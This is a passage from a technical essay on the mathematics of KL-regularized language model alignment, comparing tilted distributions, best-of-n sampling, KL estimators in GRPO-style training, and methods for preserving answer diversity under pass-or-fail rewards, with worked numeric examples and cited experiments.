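Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, use a Lagrange multiplier λ to prove that a tilted distribution maximizes mean reward under a KL budget Δ. They subtract λ(KL − Δ) from the mean reward, maximize the result for a fixed λ, and then choose λ so that the solution uses exactly the budget. For fixed λ, this objective is the penalized objective plus the constant λΔ, so the solution is the tilted distribution with β = λ. The coefficient β is therefore the extra mean reward per nat from slightly increasing the budget.

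The penalized optimum also gives a direct proof. Take the tilted distribution whose KL from the base model is exactly Δ. No policy q has a higher J, so

mean reward of q ≤ mean reward of tilted + β × (KL(q || base) − Δ)

If q's KL divergence from the base distribution is at most Δ nats, the last term is zero or negative, so q's expected reward cannot exceed that of the tilted distribution. If q's expected reward is at least that of the tilted distribution, the last term cannot be negative, so q's divergence must be at least Δ nats. The tilted distribution is therefore optimal both under a limit on divergence and under a minimum expected reward.

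In the running example, a tilted distribution with β = 0.97 has the same KL as best-of-4 but a mean reward of 1.80 instead of 1.71. A tilted distribution with β = 1.05 matches best-of-4's mean reward with a KL of only 0.483 nats. The equivalence between a KL budget and a KL penalty ends at 3.00 nats, the KL of always returning D, because a larger budget cannot raise the mean reward any further.

With many prompts, the KL limit can apply to the average over prompts or to each prompt separately, and this choice affects β. Mroueh limits the average, which leads to a single β for all prompts and allows more KL divergence on prompts where it raises reward more. Yang and colleagues limit each prompt separately, which generally requires a different β for each. A standard training run with one β therefore corresponds to a limit on the average.

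Korbak and colleagues note that their account does not explain why, in 2022 experiments by Bai and colleagues, mean reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL during training. Tilted distributions follow this rule exactly if rewards under the base model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Tilting then raises the mean reward by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged, at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2·KL), which equals Mroueh's upper limit. This explains the observation only partly, because it compares optimal policies at different values of β, and a model partway through training need not be optimal for any β.

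### Best-of-n as a tilt by log rank

Best-of-n ignores the size of rewards, so it is not generally the tilted distribution for the reward it uses. It is, however, exactly the tilted distribution for a different reward. In the continuous case a response of rank u has weight n·uⁿ⁻¹, which can be written as

n × exp( (n − 1) ln u )

Best-of-n is a tilt with reward ln u and β = 1/(n − 1), where u is a response's rank under the base distribution, scaled from 0 to 1. Gui and colleagues put best-of-n and KL-penalized training into one class of reward-based reweightings, and an example in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* gives the logarithmic reward explicitly. For best-of-4, β is 1/3. The log rank is −0.69 at the median, −0.11 at the 90th percentile and −0.01 at the 99th, so best-of-n penalizes mediocre responses heavily but barely distinguishes among the very best.

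The same paper derives the condition under which best-of-n is also the tilted distribution for the original reward. If rewards are continuous and have a maximum, the two policies coincide only if the shortfall from that maximum has an exponential distribution with mean (n − 1)β. Many responses must then score near the maximum, with steadily fewer at lower rewards. With d equally likely responses and rewards matching this distribution, the two policies agree only approximately, but for n = 10 and d = 100 the KL between them is about 0.00002 nats.

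Win rate provides a more natural comparison for a method that uses only ranks. A response of rank u beats a fresh base sample with probability u, so the win rate is simply the mean of u. Gui and colleagues therefore treat u itself as the reward. By the result above, the policy with the highest win rate for a given KL has weights proportional to exp(cu), where a larger c allows more KL. At best-of-4's KL of 0.636 nats, c is about 4.92, and the weights are close to those of best-of-4:

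| Rank u | Best-of-4 weight | Weight under the best policy for win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 1.69 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.03 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.95 |

Best-of-4 achieves a win rate of 0.800, while the best possible at the same KL is 0.804. Gui and colleagues find that the gap is largest at n = 2, where it is below one percentage point. A developer who cares about win rate and KL can therefore gain almost nothing from a cleverer policy, though training might still be worthwhile to avoid drawing n samples for every answer.

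*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) compares methods that can only draw samples and score them. Among these methods, best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor, but more sophisticated methods can achieve higher expected reward. Similarly, in the running example, best-of-4 has a mean reward 0.08 lower than the tilted distribution with the same KL.

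### Long responses

For long responses, best-of-n and the tilted distribution can become similar even for the original reward. Yang and colleagues prove this for a very simple model, in which a response's m tokens are independent draws from one fixed distribution and its reward is the sum of the token rewards. They limit the tilted distribution's KL from the base distribution to δ nats per token and set n = exp(mδ), so that best-of-n also has a total KL of at most mδ from the base. As m grows, the KL between the two policies, divided by m, goes to zero.

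The proof first shows that the mix of tokens in best-of-n's output converges to the tilted distribution's mix, so the two policies have the same reward per token in the limit. It then shows that any policy within the budget whose mean reward is within ε of the best possible must be within ε/β nats of the tilted distribution. This second step holds for any model and reward. In the four-response example, by this bound, best-of-4 is within 0.087 nats of the tilted distribution with the same KL.

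The theorem bounds only the KL per token, so the total KL between the two policies could still grow with length, though more slowly than length. The number of samples also grows exponentially with length. For a 500-token response, a budget of 0.01 nats per token requires about 150 samples, and a budget of 0.1 requires about 5 × 10²¹. The theorem also assumes that tokens are independent, whereas real language models choose each token based on the earlier ones. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, with rewards that add up over neighbouring contexts. Many real rewards do not add up this way. For example, a single wrong step can make a whole proof worthless.

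Mroueh gives a bound for finite n that holds for any bounded reward. It shrinks as 1/√n if β stays fixed, but it contains a factor that grows exponentially as β falls. For the four-response example at n = 4, the bound is about 600 nats, which is too large to be useful. Yang and colleagues simulated random distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 outcomes, and the KL between best-of-n and the tilted distribution with the same budget never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

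### Is the exponential likelihood arbitrary?

Bayes' rule combines a prior with a likelihood, but it does not require the likelihood to be exp(r/β). The introduction to *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) calls the exponential a "peculiar and arbitrary choice" that researchers accept because it makes the mathematics convenient. Korbak and colleagues also treat it as one of several options, though the standard one.

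The optimality proof gives one defence of the exponential weighting, because it shows that no other weighting is optimal for someone who wants to trade mean reward against KL at a fixed rate. But the proof doesn't justify that objective, and someone could reasonably care about a different measure of reward or distance.

The choice makes the scale of the reward matter. If D's reward rose from 3 to 10, the ranking would not change and best-of-4 would still return D 18.5% of the time, but the tilted distribution with β = 1 would return it 99.8% of the time. Gui and colleagues note that human comparisons alone determine only the order of the rewards.

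Developers usually fix the reward's scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the odds of people preferring one response to another are exp(difference in reward). Under this assumption, when β = 1, the tilted odds between two responses are the base model's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer the first to the second. In the example, people would prefer D to A about 95% of the time. This is the best case for the exponential, but real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and developers usually choose β based on how well the trained model performs.

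### Uncertainty and exploration

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the supposed posterior ignores the agent's uncertainty. They describe an agent that repeatedly chooses one of N actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either always 2 or always −2, and the agent does not know which. The rest give slightly less than 1. The agent should try the second action once, because a single try reveals its reward and loses at most 3 compared with choosing the first action.

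By contrast, an agent that weights actions by the exponential of their estimated reward rarely tries the second action. If both possibilities are equally likely, that action has an expected reward of zero, so with 100 actions and β = 1 the agent tries it only about once in 270 turns, even though it has a 50% chance of being the best action. The "posterior" probability of choosing an action is therefore not the probability that the action is optimal. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that a small modification, called K-learning, fixes this.

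Their objection concerns control in unknown environments, and they grant that the exponential approach has worked well where exploration is not the bottleneck. For a language model with a fixed reward function, the tilted distribution is well defined whether or not anyone has found the high-reward responses. Exploration affects whether training reaches that distribution, which is the second of the two decisions that Korbak and colleagues separate. But the objection applies again if the reward is an estimate of what people want, because the formula treats a confident score of 3 and a wild guess of 3 as equally strong evidence.

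### Does staying near the base model have value in itself?

Korbak and colleagues argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that produces only the single best text. Readers disagreed about this in an online discussion of the work. One replied that the best choice is not random, and that a model should usually give the answer that looks best given what it knows. On this view, closeness to web text is a convenience that keeps the model exploring and slows the policy's changes enough for the reward model to keep up. The reader suggested that someone who wants ten different answers should reward difference directly, for instance by asking for a solution on the assumption that the earlier ones failed.

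Korbak and colleagues concede that for translation or summarization one may care only about the best output, but they see two advantages in keeping a full distribution. It can show how uncertain the model is, and procedures that combine many samples often beat the single most probable output. The second advantage does not fully answer the objection, because the most probable output may not be the one with the highest reward. The first is stronger, although the spread of answers that a KL penalty preserves may not reflect real uncertainty.

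Another reader gave two other reasons for keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original. If people will never be able to give reliable feedback on hard questions, such as whether a complex answer is true, staying near existing data limits the damage from bad feedback. And if the model is meant to predict the world, a KL penalty lets us interpret training as picking out one conditional distribution of the original predictor. A further reply suggested that the disagreement is about whether one wants a decision-maker acting in the world or a model of a distribution over texts.

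The mathematics cannot settle this, since it takes the penalty as given. Among responses with equal rewards, the penalized optimum keeps the base model's odds, as a filter does, which is useful if those odds carry information that the reward leaves out. If the reward already includes everything that matters, the penalty only makes the policy worse. In the example with β = 1, it lowers the mean reward from 3 to 1.76 and leaves the worst response with a probability of 15%. Closeness to the base model is therefore part of the goal for a predictor, but it is useful to a decision-maker only to the extent that the reward is incomplete or unreliable.

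### When training code follows a different gradient

This all applies to the stated objective, which common training code does not always follow. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so programs estimate the KL from responses the model generates. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studies two popular estimators, K1 and K3. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the current policy. K1 adds up −ln ρ over the tokens, and K3 adds up ρ − 1 − ln ρ. Both give the correct KL on average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample.

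Training needs the gradient of the KL, meaning how it would change with the model's parameters. Changing the parameters has two effects: it changes the estimate for each response, and it changes how often the model produces that response. Programs usually capture only one of these. Adding the estimate to the reward captures the change in frequency, while adding it to the loss captures the change in the estimate. Shah and colleagues, building on two other papers from 2025, by Tang and Munos and by Zhang and colleagues, found that only one of the four combinations gives the correct gradient on average:

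| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Incorrect | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of a forward KL at each token | Stable |

When K1 is used in the loss, its gradient is the gradient of ln q(y), which averages to zero over samples from q because probabilities sum to 1. The penalty therefore adds noise without pulling the model towards the base.

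GRPO popularized putting K3 in the loss. This penalizes KL(base || policy) at each token instead of the KL(policy || base) in the stated objective, which changes the optimal policy. If A, B, C and D were single tokens and β were 1, the optimum would multiply each response's base probability by 1/(λ − r), where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Here λ is 3.09, and the probabilities are 0.162, 0.144, 0.138 and 0.557. D is almost twice as probable as under the tilted distribution, and the policy's KL from the base model is 1.04 nats, compared with 0.53 under the stated objective. The policy is still a simple reweighting of the base model, but it is no longer the Bayesian posterior.

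Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. K1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, did better than K3 in the loss for both models. For Qwen with β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. Two models are too few to show where the correct gradient matters most.

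In on-policy training, where each update uses fresh responses from the current model, adding the KL estimate to both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, up to a constant factor, for both K1 and K3. Large training runs often save time by learning from responses that a slightly older version of the model generated. In that setting, none of the four combinations of estimator (K1 or K3) and placement (reward or loss) gives the correct gradient, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each kept training stable in cases where it was unstable without a penalty.

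## Pass-or-fail rewards: when filtering and KL-penalized training share a target, and why training misses it

With graded rewards, best-of-n and KL-penalized training usually have slightly different optimal policies. A pass-or-fail verifier removes this difference because both methods then keep the base model's relative odds among passing responses and among failing ones, and can change only the share of responses that pass.

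Let b be the base model's pass rate on a prompt and μ the policy's pass rate. Every passing response has weight μ/b, every failing response has weight (1 − μ)/(1 − b), and

KL = μ ln(μ/b) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − b))

Best-of-n fails only when all n draws fail, so its pass rate is μ = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ, where b is the base pass rate. The tilted distribution multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β), so μ/(1 − μ) = exp(1/β) × b/(1 − b). Treating best-of-n as a tilted distribution assumes that it breaks ties at random or, equivalently, returns the first response that passes. A rule that preferred the shortest passing response would change the relative odds among passing responses, which tilting leaves unchanged.

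With a pass-or-fail verifier, best-of-n produces a tilted distribution, which has the lowest possible KL from the base distribution for its mean reward. With the graded rewards of the four-response example, best-of-n's mean reward was 0.08 below the highest achievable at the same KL.

As n grows or β shrinks, μ approaches 1 and both methods approach the filtered model, whose KL divergence from the base model is −ln b nats. KL(filtered || policy) equals −ln μ, which falls to zero, but KL(policy || filtered) stays infinite as long as μ < 1.

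### One n, many values of β

If the base model passes a prompt 10% of the time, all 22 draws fail with probability 0.9²², or 0.098, so best-of-22 passes 90.2% of the time. This raises the odds of passing by a factor of 82, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.23. The KL of best-of-22 from the base model is 1.76 nats, below the standard formula's upper bound of 2.14. The filtered model's KL is 2.30 nats.

On a prompt with a base pass rate of 50%, best-of-22 fails about once in four million attempts. The matching β is 0.066 and the KL is 0.69 nats, although the bound is still 2.14. The last column below uses the β that matched best-of-22 on the 10% prompt.

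| Base pass rate | Best-of-22 pass rate | Matching β | KL of best-of-22 | KL of filtered model | Pass rate at β = 0.227 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 4.61 | 45.4% |
| 10% | 90.2% | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 90.2% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 0.066 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 98.8% |

A fixed β multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor on every prompt. With best-of-n, that factor is close to n when passes are very rare and rises steeply with the base pass rate. At the same average KL, best-of-n therefore has a higher KL on easy prompts and a lower KL on hard ones than a single β does. The resulting loss in average pass rate can be small. If half the prompts have a base pass rate of 10% and half 50%, best-of-22 passes 95.1% of the time on average, and a single β with the same average KL passes 95.2%.

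Dymetman concludes that β is a poor way to specify what one wants. A 90% pass rate requires β = 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes 50% of the time. If the base model already passes 90% of the time, β must be infinite, so the reward has no effect. Dymetman would rather set the target pass rate, estimate the base pass rate b by running the verifier on a batch of base samples, and calculate β from the two.

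If the verifier is still available when users ask questions, no training is necessary. On the 10% prompt, a program that samples until a response passes, but gives up after 22 failures, needs 9.0 draws on average. Without the limit, it needs 10 on average, and its output follows the filtered distribution exactly. Training is useful when the verifier will be unavailable, when ten draws take too much compute, or when the developer hopes the improvement will carry over to new problems.

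### What the reward leaves undecided

Many developers train on verifiable tasks with β at or near zero. At exactly zero, the objective is just the pass rate, so every policy that always passes gets the maximum score of 1. The objective therefore gives the same score to the filtered model and to a policy that always returns one memorized passing answer.

Any positive β breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model, but only weakly. Suppose the base pass rate is 10% and the memorized answer has a base probability of one in a million. The filtered model is then 2.3 nats from the base, and the memorizing policy is 13.8. At β = 0.001, this changes the objective by only 0.0115, so the memorizing policy scores higher if its pass rate is 1.2 percentage points above that of the more varied policy. At this β, one percentage point of pass rate offsets 10 nats of KL.

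Dymetman illustrates the consequence with five responses, three of which pass. One policy nearly matches the filtered distribution but gives 7% of its probability to failing responses. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. The first policy scores higher on the objective when β is large, and the second scores higher when β is below about 0.064, even though the first is far closer to the filtered distribution in total variation (0.07 against 0.54).

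The filtered model passes every time and beats both policies, so none of this would matter if training could reach it. But a network may be unable to represent it, as Kim and colleagues proved for some base models and checks. Memorizing one answer is easier, because the network only has to make one particular token very probable at each step, whereas matching the filtered model requires the right probabilities at every branch of the tree. Dymetman therefore expects small β to push an imperfect model toward a few easy answers, but offers this as a qualitative prediction without a proof.

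### Twenty-seven sequences

Dymetman tested the prediction on a problem small enough to compute exactly. The responses are the 27 sequences of three tokens, where each token is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, so nine sequences pass. The base model has randomly generated probabilities and passes about 35% of the time, and its third token can depend on both earlier tokens. The trained model is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, so the last token can't depend directly on the first.

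Dymetman maximized the KL-penalized objective at various values of β. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, is about 3.1 nats near the base model and 2.0 for the filtered model.

| β | Entropy | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | (0,0,0) 37%, the rest over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | (0,0,0) 63%, (1,1,1) 20%, (2,2,2) 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | (0,0,0) 97%, most of the rest on (0,2,0) and (0,1,0) |
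| 0.05 | 0.06 | (0,0,0) 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | (0,0,0) 99.6% |

At the smallest values of β, the trained model's pass rate is close to 1, but its total variation distance from the filtered model is about 0.67, although a bigram model can get within 0.37. KL(filtered || model) reaches 6.3 nats, compared with 1.02 for the bigram model that minimizes it. The pattern held for eight random base models. At β = 0.02, their trained versions passed 99.6% of the time on average, with a mean entropy of 0.23.

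The bigram restriction explains only part of this collapse. For a bigram model to pass every time, each middle token must occur with only one first token and one last token. That leaves one passing sequence for each middle token, or three of the original nine. But a model that copies its previous token can return (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (2,2,2) in any proportions. If it keeps the base model's proportions, it passes every time and has a lower KL from the base than a model that always returns (0,0,0), so it scores higher at every positive β. The drop from three sequences to one is therefore a failure of the optimization, which started at the base model and reached a worse solution.

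Another of Dymetman's runs supports this reading. Training from the base model still collapsed when β was small, even though the model could represent the filtered distribution exactly. The initial pull toward a higher pass rate was so strong that the model settled near a single answer before it got close to the filtered distribution. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

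In the same experiment, the bigram model with the lowest forward KL to the filtered distribution keeps its variety but passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. Someone who wanted one correct answer would choose the collapsed model. When a network cannot have both variety and a high pass rate, the choice of divergence determines how much of each it loses.

### Chance in small batches

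Dymetman's toy model calculates every gradient exactly, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few responses per prompt. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, argue that this sampling can destroy variety by itself. They start from the fact that the tilted distribution preserves the base model's odds between passing responses, so dropping any of them doesn't improve the objective.

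Their toy model has 300 possible responses. Two groups of 20 responses pass, with equal starting probabilities, and the model already passes about 96% of the time. They trained it with a GRPO-style objective, drawing 8, 16 or 32 responses per update. The two groups would stay equally likely with unlimited samples, but with finite samples one gets ahead by chance. That group then appears more often in later batches and receives more reinforcement, which widens the gap. Smaller batches generally made the imbalance worse.

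In a larger set of 900 runs, some of which began with unequal groups, Li and colleagues found that a group's expected count fell below one response per batch within 1,000 steps in 92.4% of runs. Only 2.6% of those groups rose back above one within the next 200 updates, and the typical group kept shrinking toward zero. A KL penalty with β of 0.01 or 0.05 did not prevent this. The penalty favours bringing the lost group back, but the algorithm can act on that only when it samples a response from the group.

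Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found a related effect in a small transformer that learns to find paths through a graph. Without a KL penalty, the variety of its paths kept falling even after it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. They prove that with rewards of 1 and 0, training without the penalty has the same loss as supervised training on the model's own correct samples. Once every sample is correct, the model trains on all its own samples, and chance differences in how often it samples each path accumulate. Adding a KL penalty preserved variety but sometimes lowered accuracy.

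To counter the drift, Li and colleagues store varied correct solutions from the base model before training, then rehearse a stored solution only when the current model gives it a lower probability than the base model did. On six mathematics benchmarks, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters trained this way solved an average of 24.9% of problems in one attempt, against 24.8% with GRPO. The share solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 45.4% to 46.9%. This gain is small, but the explanation does predict an improvement in repeated attempts.

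### Is the target itself too narrow?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the target itself often lacks variety, so even perfect optimization would not produce much of it. Tilting multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(reward gap/β), so a small β turns even a slight reward gap into an enormous difference in probability. With equal base probabilities, a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the better response is e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as probable as the other. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay the same as under the base model, so a correct answer that is rare under the base model stays rare relative to a common correct one, however small β is.

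Li and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from these unchanged odds because they define diversity differently from GX-Chen and colleagues. They consider diversity preserved if training keeps the base model's odds among correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward answer to have a high probability. By that standard, a base model that gives one correct answer fifteen times the probability of another is already too narrow, and so is its filtered version.

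The narrow target cannot explain every training failure. Researchers often measure coverage by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses passes. The tilted distribution's pass rate on each prompt is at least as high as the base model's, so its pass@k is also at least as high. A trained model whose pass@k falls below the base model's on the problems it trained on has therefore missed the target.

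GX-Chen and colleagues' own test supports the same conclusion. They asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs converged on a single answer, usually 1, which the base model favoured. The target has the base model's odds in every run, so it can't explain why some runs settled on 1 and others on 2, but the drift that Li and colleagues describe can.

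To change the target, GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the reward. Their method, called MARA, picks the passing response z in the batch with the highest base probability and gives every passing response y the reward

r(z) + β ( ln base(z) − ln base(y) )

The extra term cancels the base odds, so the new target makes all passing responses equally probable. In the four-response example, if C and D pass, the filtered model returns them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, while the small-β limit of MARA's target gives each a probability of 0.5. This increases the KL divergence relative to the base model from 1.61 to 1.75 nats.

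In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs gave the two answers almost equally often, without losing correctness. For open-ended chat prompts, a reward model replaces the verifier, and responses that score above a threshold count as good. On these prompts, MARA with a reverse KL penalty averaged 4.14 distinct kinds of answer in ten responses, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model. These gaps are smaller than the standard errors of about 0.25. MARA with a forward KL penalty did better, averaging 4.62.

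Whether equal probability is a good aim depends on what the verifier leaves out. It makes sense for a coin flip, or for a chemist who wants many different candidate molecules, another of the paper's test cases. It makes less sense when the base odds are informative. In Kim and colleagues' potato example, MARA's target would make South America and Africa equally probable. The target is also strange if taken literally for long responses, because correct proofs padded with pointless steps vastly outnumber concise ones. In practice, MARA adjusts only the responses the model samples, so it doesn't get far toward this target.

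Some other remedies also aim at equal shares. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to reward maximization itself, which the KL penalty only opposes. Its remedy divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the policy learns to sample outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame reverse KL and add a loss term that pulls the model toward a target distribution over each batch of samples. On hard optimization problems such as route planning, their method reached an average solution quality of 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. This gain is weak evidence about which direction of KL is better, because their target depends only on reward, not on the base odds, and their loss is a squared error that stands in for forward KL.

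### Training toward the filtered model directly

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered model as the target and change the measure of distance. Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences that runs from forward KL, at α = 0, to reverse KL, as α approaches 1. Up to a constant factor, a passing response earns

( filtered(y) / policy(y) )¹⁻ᵅ − 1

and a failing one earns −1. At α = 0, a passing response that is half as probable as it should be earns 1, and one that is twice as probable as it should be earns −0.5, so training corrects the balance among correct answers. At α = 0.999 both earn almost exactly 0, and all that remains is the difference between passing and failing, as in plain reward maximization.

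Kruszewski and colleagues prove that each divergence splits into a penalty for failing and a term for the wrong balance among passing responses. For a policy that fails 10% of the time, the failure penalty is 0.105 at α = 0, 0.21 at α = 0.5 and about 100 at α = 0.999. The balance term stays moderate, so an α near 1 favors pass rate over variety, as a small β does.

The method needs each problem's base pass rate to calculate filtered(y). Kruszewski and colleagues estimate it during training from four responses per problem, and estimating it from 128 base samples instead gave no clear improvement. They also cap the reward at 10, because training is otherwise unstable when α is 0.5 or less. With α = 0 and a fixed set of base samples, the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the responses that pass.

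They tested it on formal proofs in Lean, where trying many different proofs can help. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on about 10,000 problems and sampled 256 attempts at each of 200 new problems. The entropy column measures the variety of the earlier results, such as lemmas, that the proofs relied on.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of results used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
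| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

Training with GRPO and no KL penalty made the model much more reliable on single attempts, but it solved 11 fewer problems than the base model when given 256 attempts at each. On one problem the researchers examined, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO-trained model were identical. α-DPG with α = 0.25 had the highest coverage of the methods tested, and α = 0.999 roughly matched GRPO's results. Raising α between these values traded coverage for accuracy, as the theory predicts.

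GRPO with a strong KL penalty is a simpler remedy and does almost as well, coming within 1.3 percentage points of α = 0.25 on single attempts and within three problems on coverage. α = 0.96 looks like the best compromise, with nearly GRPO's accuracy and ten more problems solved, but coverage drops to 81.5% at α = 0.97, so chance probably accounts for some of that gap. The evidence comes from only one task and one base model.

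All of these models are far from the filtered model, which would pass on every attempt at any problem that the base model can solve at all. Kruszewski and colleagues do not know how much of the lost variety comes from what the network can represent and how much from the path that training takes. They suggest starting training with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the path would account for at least part of the loss. The path mattered in Dymetman's toy model, which collapsed from one starting point and largely avoided collapse from another.

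## Fine-tuning on selected samples compared with reinforcement learning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest way to train toward the filtered model. With pass-or-fail rewards, it can have the same gradient as reinforcement learning, up to a scale factor. Whether the two methods produce the same model depends on which model supplies the samples, how many it supplies, and what the algorithm does with the samples that fail.

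### When training reproduces the selection

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL to the distribution that its examples come from. Base samples that pass the verifier follow the filtered distribution, so training on enough of them minimizes KL(filtered || model). The same holds for any selection rule. Training on best-of-n winners minimizes forward KL to the best-of-n distribution, and training on the samples that classical rejection sampling accepts minimizes forward KL to the tilted distribution.

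The trained model therefore reproduces the selected distribution if the developer has unlimited samples, the network can represent the target, training reaches the minimum of the loss, and users give the model the same prompts it trained on. In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly.

In the four-response example, the filter keeps three Cs for every D. If the training set has only four kept responses, all four are C 32% of the time, and a model that fits them perfectly never returns D. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *TailSFT*, with the filtered model as the target. They point out that standard fine-tuning can overwrite the base model's odds among correct answers by fitting the frequencies in a finite sample. Their method compares the current loss on each training response with its loss before training, and skips the responses whose loss has fallen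 most. They prove that a version of this rule, which stops training on a response once its probability has grown by a set factor, can cover the filtered model at least as well as standard fine-tuning if the factor is well chosen.

Malladi and colleagues tested the method on OLMo-3 7B with existing demonstration data. On the coding benchmark MBPP+, coverage (the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts) rose from 74.7% with standard fine-tuning to 78.8%, while single-attempt accuracy fell from 53.0% to 51.4%. Coverage did not improve on one of the three mathematics benchmarks. After further training with GRPO, the models first trained with the method had single-attempt accuracy up to 3.9 percentage points higher than those first trained with standard fine-tuning.

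A network that cannot match every target will fit some prompts better than others, and the usual way of building the training set favours the easy ones. If the developer draws the same number of base samples for each prompt and pools those that pass, each prompt's forward KL gets a weight proportional to that prompt's base pass rate. A prompt with a 1% pass rate counts one-fiftieth as much as one with a 50% pass rate. Keeping an equal number of responses for each prompt removes the imbalance, but the harder prompt then needs 50 times as many draws.

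### The policy gradient as fine-tuning

Now suppose the samples come from the current model q instead of the base model. Its pass rate p is the sum of q(y) over passing responses. Since the gradient of q(y) is q(y) times the gradient of ln q(y),

∇p = Σ q(y) ∇ln q(y), summed over passing responses

= p × (average of ∇ln q(y) over current samples that pass)

The left side is the policy gradient for a 0/1 reward without a KL penalty. The average on the right is the direction in which fine-tuning on the kept samples moves the model. For a single prompt, the two methods therefore move the model in the same direction on average, but the policy gradient step is p times as large.

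With many prompts, that factor changes the objective. Dividing ∇p by p gives the gradient of ln p, so fine-tuning on correct current samples climbs the average log pass rate, while the plain policy gradient climbs the average pass rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove that the result is exact if the program keeps sampling each prompt until it has a set number of correct responses. Programs more often draw a fixed number M, average over the correct ones and skip the prompt if there are none. The average step is then

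(1 − (1 − p)ᴹ) / p × ∇p

This is the gradient of pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@M/M. The sum equals the pass rate when M = 1 and approaches the log pass rate, up to a constant, as M grows. Davis and Recht also show that GRPO without its KL penalty approximately follows the gradient of the arcsine of the square root of the pass rate. The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies ∇p. The GRPO column is for the idealized case with exact means and variances.

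| Pass rate | Policy gradient | Correct samples from 4 draws | Sampling until correct | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3.9 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.4 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.1 |

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain pass rate. All of them reach their maximum when every response passes, so a model flexible enough to reach it would have the same pass rate under each. Davis and Recht also note that training on any of these objectives can make no progress on a problem that neither the model nor the developer can answer correctly.

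Fine-tuning on base samples and fine-tuning on current samples start with the same gradient, because the current model is initially the base model, but they diverge as training continues. Suppose that in the four-response example, C has by chance become nine times as probable as D. A fixed set of base samples contains about three Cs for every D, so training on it moves the odds back toward three to one. Fresh samples contain about nine Cs for every D, so training on them does not tend to restore the original odds. Training on correct current samples can therefore drift toward a few answers, just as reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can.

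### What repeated selection does

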